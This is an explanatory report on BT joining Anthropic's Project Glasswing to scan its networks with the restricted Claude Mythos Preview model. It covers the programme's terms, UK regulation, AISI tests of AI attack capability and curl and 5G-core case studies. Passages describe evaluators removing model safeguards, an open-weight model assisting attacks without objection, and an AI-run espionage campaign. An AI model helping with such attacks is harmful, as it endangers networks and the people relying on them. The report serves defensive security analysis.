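# BT's Membership of Anthropic's Project Glasswing

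## What BT announced in June 2026 and what it joined

Project Glasswing is a programme in which Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, lets selected organisations use a restricted AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for security flaws in their own software. The model is unusually good at finding such flaws and working out how an attacker could use them, so Anthropic did not put it on general sale when the programme began in April 2026. BT, which runs fixed and mobile networks across the UK, announced on 8 June 2026 that it had joined. Few British organisations had access to the model at the time. BT's lines also serve the customers of hundreds of other providers, so how far its membership makes UK networks safer matters to them too.

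### The announcement

Allison Kirkby, BT's chief executive, announced that BT had joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in her opening speech at the government's AI Adoption Summit, held at the Science Museum in London. The summit was about getting businesses to use AI sooner. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), the technology secretary repeated her aim for Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. Kirkby argued that AI can only work at scale on secure and resilient networks. In its press release that day, BT (2026) also quoted her promise to support "sovereign British AI capability", meaning AI that Britain can build, run or control without another state's permission. That promise was slightly at odds with joining an American company's programme.

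The government's part in this, if any, is unclear. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, thanked Kirkby at the start of her own speech and then said that AI is changing cyber security. But the published text, *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, does not mention Glasswing, and neither does Kendall's. On the public record, this was an arrangement between two companies that BT chose to announce at a government event.

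BT described the benefits it expected from membership in general terms. Joining would give it access to Mythos Preview, help it quickly find vulnerabilities and repair them before criminals could exploit them, and better protect its customers against attacks that use AI. Jon James, who runs BT Business, said joining would strengthen BT's own security capability and so protect its networks, its customers and "the wider UK". BT cited one current figure, the four million attacks it says it prevents each day, but this describes its existing defences. ISPreview's *BT to Harness Claude Mythos AI Preview to Boost UK Telecoms Security* (2026) reported the news alongside an open letter that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had sent to telecoms providers in April.

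### What BT runs

BT calls itself the UK's leading provider of fixed and mobile telecoms. At the time of the announcement it had four customer-facing units. Consumer served households, Business served companies and public services in the UK, and International served multinationals and foreign public bodies. The fourth, Openreach, owns the fixed lines that connect homes and offices to the network. It is a wholly owned subsidiary with its own governance. It sells wholesale access to those lines to more than 700 communications providers, so a household that buys broadband from a BT competitor may well be using an Openreach line.

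BT's full-fibre network had reached 24.1 million premises and its newest 5G service covered 81% of the population, according to its *Results for the half year to 30 September 2026* (2026). In October BT bought TalkTalk, a rival with 2.5 million customers, though a regulatory review of the purchase was still open in November. Some of BT's business customers run essential services themselves. BT's *Trading Statement* (2026), from July, lists new connectivity contracts with Scottish Water and Royal Mail.

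This is why telecoms counts as critical national infrastructure, the term for systems whose failure would seriously harm the country. If an attacker disabled a system that Openreach's wholesale customers share, people who had never dealt with BT could lose their connections at the same moment, as could organisations that other people depend on. BT also sells managed security services, monitoring and defending other organisations' systems for a fee. An intruder who got into this part of BT might find a route into its clients' systems. Both scenarios are inferences from BT's structure, and BT did not describe either when it announced its membership.

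### From flaw to repair

When Glasswing launched, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found a mistake in OpenBSD's code that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system known for tight security, and organisations use it to run firewalls.

The mistake was a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. It let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Many flaws are difficult or impossible to use in practice, so a flaw with a working exploit is far more urgent than one without.

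Before a flaw is repaired, someone has to triage it, which means checking that it is real, judging how serious it is and deciding how soon to deal with it. Triage of the OpenBSD flaw would have pointed towards urgency, because a stranger could trigger the crash over a network and some of the machines at risk were firewalls, which are meant to block outside attacks. OpenBSD's maintainers then wrote a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed, so an organisation running an old copy of the software remains open to the exploit even after the patch is published.

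Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, found that an AI model asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code contains any. Triage was laborious because tentative reports, full of words like "possibly", vastly outnumbered solid ones, and someone had to examine each before dismissing it. Cloudflare considered Mythos Preview a clear improvement, particularly because it can combine several flaws into a working demonstration of an attack. A security team can run the demonstration to see whether it works, which is quicker than debating a tentative report.

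### The programme BT joined

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Most of them make software or equipment that many other organisations rely on. JPMorganChase was the only bank, and none of the partners was a telecoms operator. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

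Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long, and expected that some people who gained access to them would not use them carefully. It reasoned that defenders who started early could fix flaws before that happened. Anthropic also said it did not yet have safeguards good enough to prevent misuse if the model were released generally, so for the time being it controlled the risk by choosing who could use it.

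Members were to use the model on their most important systems. Anthropic expected them to search their code for flaws, test finished programs without looking at the source code, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks that show how an intruder might get in. Members were also to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

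Anthropic put up to $100 million of credits for using the model into the programme and gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. At those prices, analysing 100 million tokens of code and producing 10 million tokens of output would cost $3,750. That is a small sum for a company of BT's size, but a thorough search might involve many such jobs, and the price excludes the wages of the people who do the triage.

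Anthropic enlarged the programme on 2 June. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the existing membership at roughly 50 and said Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. The new group included industries that had little representation in the first, including power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but did not publish an estimate for each partner.

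Every new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic did not specify them in the announcement, but they seem to have been more than a formality. Herald Business' *South Korean firms and government agency join Anthropic-led security initiative* reported in early June that Samsung Electronics and the chipmaker SK Hynix had signed up and were still going through the final checks, while the mobile operator SK Telecom said it already had access. An organisation could therefore call itself a member some time before it used the model. BT said that membership gave it access, but did not say whether it had started work.

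### Whether BT belonged to the June expansion

Neither BT nor Anthropic said that BT was one of the 150 new members, though it is natural to assume so because several reports of BT's news also mentioned the expansion. Anthropic named none of the new members in its announcement, and BT gave no joining date.

There is still fairly good circumstantial evidence that BT joined as part of the June expansion. BT announced its membership six days after the expansion, which brought in communications among other industries. Better evidence comes from Converge Digest's *Verizon Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Test AI Cybersecurity* (2026), which reported that the American operator Verizon, when it announced its own membership on 15 May, said it was the only telecommunications provider in the programme. If that was correct, BT joined between 15 May and 8 June, a period that includes the expansion.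 However, Verizon may not have known about members that had not announced they had joined. TelecomTV's *What’s up with… BT, AMD, Telenor* placed SK Telecom in the new cohort but described BT only as the latest operator to sign up. BT probably joined with the June group, but this is an inference.

### First to confirm, and first to join

BT claimed to be the first UK company to *confirm* its membership. Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* kept that wording, as did TelcoTitans' *BT joins exclusive telco cohort in Anthropic’s frontier AI security project* (2026), which added that BT was the first European operator on the list. The headline of TechRadar's *‘AI is changing cyber security fast'* called BT the first UK firm to join, but the article's opening line described it as the first to "publicly confirm membership". Telecompaper's *BT becomes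 first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing* left out the qualification about confirming membership entirely.

The two claims differ because Anthropic never named most of the early members. A British company could have been among the 40 or so unnamed organisations in April without saying so. Banks were the obvious candidates. On 16 April Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said in a television interview that UK financial institutions would get the model "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Bank cyber teams on red alert as Anthropic promises them Mythos* reported that regulators had called in the banks that same week to discuss the model, and that White spoke of significant interest from British chief executives.

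For the large British banks, that week became a wait of at least three months. Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and the finance ministry's appointed "AI champion" for the sector, told Reuters that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the UK operations of American lenders (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, 14 July). The chief executive of one of the country's largest banks had said the week before that the big British lenders still had no date for access. In the meantime, some turned to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a restricted security model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Retail Banker International reported that NatWest and Santander were already using it and that Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide were due to receive it.

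White's promise was partly kept, since a few banks in Britain did get the model, but the institutions most people would have taken it to mean did not. This makes it less likely that a large British bank had quietly joined before BT, and it makes BT's access look somewhat exceptional among big British companies. But Rees said "mainly", which leaves room for a British bank or two, and she was describing July, so her account cannot settle who had joined by 8 June. The claim that BT was the first to confirm its membership is well supported. BT may also have been the first to join, but nobody has published the evidence that would show it.

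BT was the third telecoms company to announce its membership, after Verizon and SK Telecom. Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, said in May that his security team had been testing the model for "several months", as quoted in TelecomTV's *What's up with… BT, Verizon, AST SpaceMobile*. The programme had been public for less than six weeks at that point, so Verizon had probably started before the launch, as Anthropic says many of its partners did. SK Telecom announced its membership on 3 June according to Herald Business, or 4 June according to Digital Today. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the company lost its access soon afterwards at the White House's request, days before a wider US order of 12 June.

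In November, BT made a larger claim on its half-year results page, that it had become Glasswing's "first non-US partner". The order of events casts doubt on this. On 3 June, five days before Kirkby's speech, South Korea's science ministry confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a government body, had access through the programme, according to Lee's *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. SK Telecom had also spoken publicly before Kirkby did. BT may have signed its agreement before either Korean organisation and announced it later, but it has given no date to show this, so its June wording is safer to repeat.

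### What BT did not disclose

BT's release leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the arrangement. The largest omission is which systems BT meant to examine. These could have been Openreach's ordering and line-management software, the core of the mobile network, customer accounts, the tools of its security business, or all of them. The choice matters because a flaw in the system that routes calls would have very different consequences from a flaw in a billing page. BT also did not say whether it would examine only software it wrote itself or its suppliers' products too.

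Several terms of BT's access are not public: how long it was to last, how many staff could use the model, what BT code or network data would pass through Anthropic's systems, and whether BT could use the model on behalf of its security customers. On 6 October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move to the "Specialized Access" tier of a broader scheme for security professionals. That tier includes newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1. BT did not specify on its November results page which model it was using by then.

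Anthropic's list prices are known, but BT's bill is not. BT did not say whether it had received any of the free credits or how much staff time it had set aside. It also named no measure of success, such as the number of serious flaws it hoped to repair in a year or how soon it would fix a flaw after finding it. Its July trading statement did not mention Glasswing. In its November results, BT listed the programme among its achievements for customers, between a new security product developed with Microsoft and an iPhone feature exclusive to its mobile brand EE, but gave no figure for flaws found or repaired.

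## The case for giving BT early access

BT has said little about why it wanted Mythos Preview, beyond hoping to find flaws before criminals do. The fuller case for giving it early access comes from Anthropic, British security officials and outside commentators, most of whom were not writing about BT. They argue that AI that finds flaws cheaply will spread, first to more AI companies and then to anyone who can download a model, and that attackers will use it. In their view, an operator that searches its own systems before that happens can repair the flaws while few outsiders can find them. Since Anthropic cannot safely give the model to everyone at once, they say, the operators whose failure would hurt the most people should go first.

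### The argument step by step

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. It warned that they could release these models without safeguards against misuse, and that attacks could then become much more frequent and harder to predict.

Aybars Tuncdogan made a more general case in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. OpenAI and a Chinese security company had already announced similar tools, so he treated Mythos as one example of a capability that was likely to spread. He compared it with Metasploit and other hacking tools that caused similar alarm when they became widely available in the 2000s. Both attackers and defenders came to use them routinely. Tuncdogan thinks the danger lies in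 the period before defenders adapt, and that they can reduce most of the short-term risks by adopting the new tools quickly.

Some attackers already use AI. In April the UK Government said that hostile states and criminals were increasingly using automated AI systems to find and exploit vulnerabilities. It also said that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), its technical authority on cyber security, had handled more than twice as many nationally significant incidents in 2025 as in 2024, but did not say how many involved AI. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy that sells cyber defence, describes specific cases. One is an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in autumn 2025, that AI carried out almost entirely. In another, from August 2026, suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an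 Asian country.

Hackers were already targeting telecoms networks before Project Glasswing. In its yearly security report, Ofcom (2026) named Salt Typhoon, a China-based hacking group that spied across 80 countries, as the key threat to UK telecoms infrastructure in the year to September 2025. The group exploited suppliers and old systems still in use, and it would presumably use any tool that made flaws easier to find.

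Supporters can also point to a case where searching early worked. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine public bodies used advanced AI models to scan code they had already published. They spent £13,000 on the models and produced 407 findings. The most serious could have let an intruder bypass a login or run commands on a government system. The teams dealt with all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. BT's task would be harder because much of its code is presumably private, and the government teams could give public code to an AI company with little extra review.

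Without a search like this, flaws can last a long time. Tuncdogan cites research by RAND, an American think tank, which found that exploits for undisclosed flaws stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after someone privately discovered the flaws. If BT finds such a flaw first, it may close a route that an attacker would otherwise have used for years.

Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need tools like this, but until it can release the model generally, it has to choose who gets access first. Its test is how much harm a successful attack would do. BT has a strong claim on that test because so many rival providers depend on Openreach's lines.

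Operators such as BT need to search for flaws themselves, because a router manufacturer cannot check how BT has set up its routers or what software BT has written. It is still reasonable to argue that equipment makers should get access before operators, since one repair by a manufacturer can protect every network that uses its router. Anthropic roughly followed that order in April.

### How Anthropic's forecast has held up

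The June forecast was Anthropic's second. When it announced Mythos Preview in April, it expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A close rival appeared within about three weeks. On 30 April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview.

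In June Anthropic shortened the period and widened the claim to "many" companies. Six months from then ended on 2 December 2026 and twelve will end in June 2027, so it is too early for a final verdict. The capability has spread, however. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported in July that four publicly available closed models, which people can use only through the developer, had completed the 32-step attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a better defended test network. AISI had expected that network to defeat every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

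AISI's testers switched off the safeguards that OpenAI's public versions have against this sort of use. Anthropic was also worried about models without safeguards, and its forecast about them has only partly come true. In July AISI and its American counterpart, NIST's CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, run it privately and remove its restrictions.

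According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 assisted with attacks without objecting and completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. It was much weaker at building exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome, the leading American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which gives an attacker full control, in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

The ability to find flaws seems to be spreading faster than the ability to exploit them. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reported in June that two publicly available models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, could match Mythos at finding bugs with extra prompting.

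OpenAI moved faster than Anthropic estimated in April. Anthropic's June forecast looks right about the direction, though the evidence for "many" companies is weaker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models comparable to OpenAI's newest to appear during 2027. Those OpenAI models appear to be more capable than Mythos Preview, so an open equivalent of Mythos Preview could come sooner.

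### What UK authorities asked for

British authorities had been pressing companies to act for almost two months when BT announced its membership. On 15 April, the week after Anthropic announced the model, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote an open letter to business leaders. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), gave AISI's estimate that the capabilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before.

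The ministers' requests were fairly modest. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, and companies to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, follow NCSC advice and join its free warning service. They said the same measures protect against traditional threats, because most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords. BT sells security services, so it presumably did most of this already.

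The following week, Ofcom sent communications providers a letter that applied more directly to BT. ISPreview's *Ofcom Asks UK Telecoms Providers to Assess Security Risks of Frontier AI* (2026) reproduced the text. Natalie Black, Ofcom's group director for infrastructure and connectivity, told providers to assess the security risks from "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, and to take appropriate action in line with their legal duties. She expected them to follow the government's Telecommunications Code of Practice and any relevant NCSC advice, and said Ofcom would contact them to review their progress.

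The two letters differed slightly on how alarming the model was. Black called Mythos Preview "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than earlier models, whereas Kendall and Jarvis had called it "substantially more capable" at cyber offence. All three cited AISI's testing.

The NCSC mostly advised organisations to do familiar things faster. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, expected AI to make flaws easier, quicker and cheaper to find, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. He told organisations to reduce their exposure to attack, install security updates rapidly and watch for intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned them to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as suppliers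 used AI to uncover old flaws.

The warnings became more urgent after BT joined. On 22 June leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). By December, Help Net Security reported, Haigh was advising organisations to patch within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

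The NCSC encouraged defenders to use AI themselves. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint article with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate threats, and respond to attacks. The article is the official advice closest to what BT did, although AISI's introduction recommends no particular model.

None of these texts required BT to join Glasswing. Kendall, Jarvis and Black all cited Mythos in their letters as a reason to strengthen defences. BT could have responded by using another company's AI tools or installing updates faster. Supporters can fairly say that joining was one reasonable response to what officials asked for.

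### What the law requires

Ofcom's letter carried some weight because BT has legal duties to protect its network. Since October 2022, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 has required companies that run public telecoms networks or services to take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify and reduce the risks of a security compromise, and to prepare for one. A compromise can be an outage as well as a break-in, and if one happens, the company must limit the harm and put it right.

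The Code of Practice turns these duties into 258 more specific measures, the last due by 31 March 2028. Ofcom checks whether large and medium-sized providers follow it. BT is one of the seven providers in the top tier, each with more than £1 billion in relevant turnover.

Ofcom also enforces the Act. It can fine a provider up to 10% of its relevant turnover, or £100,000 a day for a breach that continues. For a top-tier provider, 10% would be more than £100 million. But Ofcom did not use its enforcement powers under the Act in the year to September 2025. It found that around half of the top-tier providers were likely to miss deadlines for controlling who can get into their systems, but decided that this was not yet serious enough for a formal investigation. Ofcom did not name those providers, so it is unclear whether BT was one of them. The two fines it did issue, £700,000 for Vonage and £122,500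 for Gigaclear, concerned the reliability of their services and came under separate rules. Fear of a fine seems unlikely to have driven BT to join Glasswing.

The Act lets providers choose their own tools, so a company could meet its duties without Mythos Preview. A company that used the model could still breach those duties if it left serious flaws unrepaired. In its AI strategy of 4 June, Ofcom (2026) said that it regulates outcomes and that companies can deploy AI without its approval if they are confident they can do so responsibly.

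In the same strategy, Ofcom announced a review of whether its security rules might be discouraging companies from using AI in their defences. It began asking operators how they use AI in cyber security and whether any requirements create unintended barriers. The rules expect operators to understand and closely oversee their security controls, which may be difficult if an AI system makes some of the judgements. Ofcom thought AI was becoming more trustworthy but still had problems. It said the findings would inform its policy work and could support government decisions, but its description of the review gave no date for a result. BT announced its membership four days later, so any such barriers did not stop it from joining, though they could still affect which systems it lets the model examine.

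### How long the head start lasts

Timing is the weakest part of the supporters' case. A head start helps only if BT uses it before attackers catch up, and BT may not have had long. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI described the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

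A gap of that length after Mythos Preview's launch on 7 April would put an open model of similar ability between early August and early November. BT announced its membership on 8 June, which would have left it two to five months before such a model appeared. This calculation is rough. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump, and Kimi K3's weak results on exploits suggest that they would take longer.

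Even so, a few months is not much time for a company with as many systems as BT. It would have to choose what to search, check the results and arrange repairs, some of which might depend on suppliers. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws is now the bottleneck.

Supporters have two good answers. A repaired flaw stays repaired, so BT would benefit even if it fixed only part of its network in time. Glasswing members have also since gained access to newer models than Mythos Preview, so BT could stay some months ahead of attackers who rely on open models for as long as Anthropic keeps giving it the latest model.

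BT may also not have needed Mythos Preview in particular. The UK Government concluded from its month of scanning that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it, and that many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. If that holds for telecoms software, BT could have started before June with a generally available model, and membership added less than supporters think. But attackers could have started too, which makes an early search more urgent, whichever model BT used. Mythos Preview probably had a clearer advantage in building working exploits, which would help BT's engineers decide what to fix first.

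BT has not published enough to show whether it used the time well.

### Whether wider access makes a leak more likely

Every new Glasswing member adds people who could misuse the model or have their logins stolen. By late April, national security concerns had led the White House to urge Anthropic not to broaden access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios.

Some supporters of Glasswing share part of this worry. In *Claude Mythos #2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the restricted release necessary and the alternatives "vastly worse", because he thought the model was too dangerous to release broadly until the most important software was more secure. This supports giving access to the organisations that maintain such software, but it does not settle how many should get it.

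The case for including BT despite the risk is that members use the model without receiving a copy of it. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model, as AISI points out, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. If comparable models were only months away, excluding BT would have done little to slow attackers and would have left it less time for repairs.

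This is a fairly convincing answer to the fear of losing control of the model, but it is less convincing about what the model produces. A list of unrepaired flaws in BT's network, complete with working exploits, would be valuable to a thief who had never used Mythos Preview, and Anthropic could not withdraw it. Tuncdogan, writing for RUSI, adds that using such tools on critical infrastructure means regularly giving them source code and system plans, so the AI company's security becomes a matter of national security. BT can limit the first risk by repairing flaws quickly, because a stolen report is of little use once the flaw is gone.

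## How much the model can find in a telecoms network

A head start is worth little unless Mythos Preview finds flaws that BT would otherwise have missed, and sceptics doubt that it will find many. They say it is only somewhat better than AI tools already on sale, and that its alarming reputation is good for Anthropic's business. They could also argue that the model cannot examine much of a telecoms network, because other companies wrote the software and BT cannot see the code.

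### What the model found in curl

The best-known sceptic is Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, and Stenberg accepted. After some weeks he was still waiting, and someone with access scanned curl for him. He described the result on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026).

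The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours' work, curl's security team agreed with one and rated it low in severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs with no security consequences, with hardly any false alarms. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools, mainly AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 fixes, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing".

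The earlier tools had the advantage of going first, when there were more easy bugs to find, and he allowed that Mythos might do better on other code. Although he has doubts about Mythos in particular, he thinks all modern AI models are good at finding flaws, and that any project that has never used one will probably discover a great many.

The list was probably short partly because, as some people argued, curl was already one of the most carefully checked programs in the world. But curl still had flaws. Soon afterwards Stenberg wrote on his blog that the project had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, with half the release cycle still to go. Reports were arriving at more than one a day, many from researchers using AI. The project may have fixed some of the twelve before the Mythos scan, but the scan probably missed others. This supports Stenberg's view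 of the model, and means BT should not treat a short list of findings as proof that its code is safe.

Commenting on AISI's test of GPT-5.5, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the model was comparable to Mythos and that anyone could already use it (Willison, 2026). Anthropic concedes that many generally available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but says they cannot find the most sophisticated ones or exploit vulnerabilities as effectively as Mythos.

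Anthropic has a commercial interest in the model's reputation. It sells Claude Security, which scans code with Anthropic's public models, and stories about dangerous AI hackers presumably help sales. That interest does not make the claims false, and AISI, which has no product to sell, also found Mythos Preview to be a step up from earlier models.

The argument about reach draws on facts from the mobile industry itself. After the model's launch, the GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, told chief executives that operators rely on suppliers to find and fix flaws in network equipment, and that many suppliers can no longer update old systems. The GSMA's *CEO Briefing* is hardly sceptical about AI, and says other models could already match or surpass Mythos. It complained that Anthropic had left out operators and their suppliers.

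Finding flaws also helps against only some break-ins. The American operator Verizon reported in *Vulnerability Exploitation Top Breach Entry Point, 2026 Industry-Wide DBIR Finds* (2026) that 31% of the breaches it studied began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability. This was the most common way in, ahead of stolen logins, for the first time in the survey's 19 years. Scanning code would not have prevented most of the other 69%. The data came from 2025, before attackers had models like Mythos.

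### How a member scans its code

A member starts by choosing what to search. Cloudflare used the model on more than fifty of its own repositories, each holding the code for one program or several related ones, including open-source projects it depends on, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Project Glasswing* (2026), a summary of the company's account. To help security teams choose, Anthropic offers a tool that maps a codebase and identifies the parts an attacker would be most likely to target.

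The model then reads the code and looks for mistakes. It usually works inside a "harness", a program that gives it instructions and tools. Anthropic's harness divides the job among several AI agents, sorts their findings and writes reports.

The next step is to confirm the suspected flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has the model write and run a test for each one before reporting it, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4, without this step, and they raised too many false alarms to be practical. Brian Grinstead, a senior Mozilla engineer, says in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that the process filters out false alarms very reliably if success is clearly defined. Errors in how a program handles memory are especially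 easy to check.

That condition may matter to BT because some flaws don't cause an obvious failure such as a crash. A billing system that shows one customer another customer's account, for example, may appear to be working normally. BT's engineers would have to tell the model what each system is supposed to prevent before it could test for that kind of flaw.

People then finish the triage and send each flaw to whoever can repair it. For open-source projects, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers. Inside a telecoms company, who should receive the report depends on who owns the code.

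BT has not said what it scans, so the next four parts analyse what an operator like BT could do with the model.

### Software BT writes

An operator of BT's size writes or commissions a lot of software, probably including systems that take orders, manage customer accounts and monitor the network. Membership helps most with this code, because BT can scan it without asking a supplier and its own engineers can repair it.

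BT's internal code has probably had less outside scrutiny than curl's, which anyone can read, so a first scan with Mythos Preview would probably find far more than one minor flaw. By Stenberg's reasoning, though, a first scan with almost any modern model would do the same. The extra benefit of Mythos Preview to BT is that it finds flaws those models would have missed and produces working exploits. Nobody outside BT knows how large that benefit is.

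### Equipment whose code belongs to suppliers

Operators buy most of their routers, mobile masts and core network systems from specialist suppliers. The core is the central part of a mobile network, which checks who subscribers are and directs their data. Suppliers usually keep the source code, the readable version that programmers write, and deliver only finished software. They can scan the source for flaws and fix them. Without it, BT can still test the finished product, but this tends to be slower and reveal less, and BT's contracts may limit the testing.

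*Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what difference source code makes when looking for flaws in mobile core software. It presents iFinder, a system that uses AI agents to find these flaws. BT would want Mythos, a different system, to do the same job. The study covered open-source cores, whose code anyone can read.

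The researchers, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, suspected a weakness in the links inside a core network. Engineers designed these links when all the equipment sat in a protected building, so the components tend to trust whatever messages they receive from one another. Operators are now moving their cores to the cloud, where outsiders may be able to reach those links. The researchers used 22 known security reports to teach iFinder to recognise misplaced trust in code. One agent then searched for similar mistakes, another consulted the industry's technical standards to see whether the missing check happened elsewhere, and a third tried to demonstrate the flaw on a test network.

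iFinder found 84 previously unknown flaws in seven open-source cores, and the software's developers confirmed 83 of them. It was far from perfect. When the researchers tested it on the 22 known flaws, it caught 15, and about a quarter of everything it reported was wrong, according to Help Net Security's *An AI tool found 84 flaws in 5G network software* (2026). People reviewed and reproduced each finding before reporting it to the developers.

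The researchers could not use iFinder on commercial 5G cores because they did not have the code. Instead, they tried some of the attacks they had developed for open-source cores on two commercial ones. Three attacks worked. One could divert a subscriber's outgoing data to an attacker on both cores, and the other two could disrupt service on one of the cores. Ziyu Lin, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that three cases were too small a sample to show how common such flaws are in commercial products.

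BT could do something similar with Mythos Preview by learning from open-source software what kinds of mistakes to expect, then testing its suppliers' products for them. But this would catch only flaws that the products share. The suppliers would probably find more by scanning their own code.

For this reason the GSMA wanted equipment makers to get access, and advised operators to ask their suppliers whether they had it and how quickly they would fix any flaws they found. Cisco, which makes network equipment, was a launch partner. Anthropic says the June expansion included hardware companies, and that many of the new members maintain code that other organisations rely on. This addresses part of the GSMA's complaint, but it is unclear how many of BT's suppliers are among the new members.

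BT could still use its own access to check how a supplier's product behaves alongside the rest of its network, which the supplier cannot easily do. It could also send the supplier a working demonstration of any flaw it finds, which would be hard to dismiss. But if the supplier does nothing, BT can only protect the equipment in some other way or replace it.

Flaws in suppliers' products have hurt operators before. In 2025, hackers got into SK Telecom's core network, apparently through a flaw in a virtual private network product, which provides secure remote access. They took data that included authentication keys for up to 23 million customers, according to TelecomTV's *Telco SecOps learnings from the SK Telecom hack*. In Verizon's survey, 48% of breaches involved a third party. Jeremy Legg, AT&T's chief technology officer, told Reuters in October that the security of outside software was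 one of the industry's problems and that AT&T could not solve it alone.

### Open-source components

BT's own programs and its suppliers' products probably contain a lot of open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change. Anyone, including attackers, can also scan it for flaws. Its maintainers, often volunteers, normally fix them, but BT could also write a fix, use it in its own copy and offer it to the maintainers.

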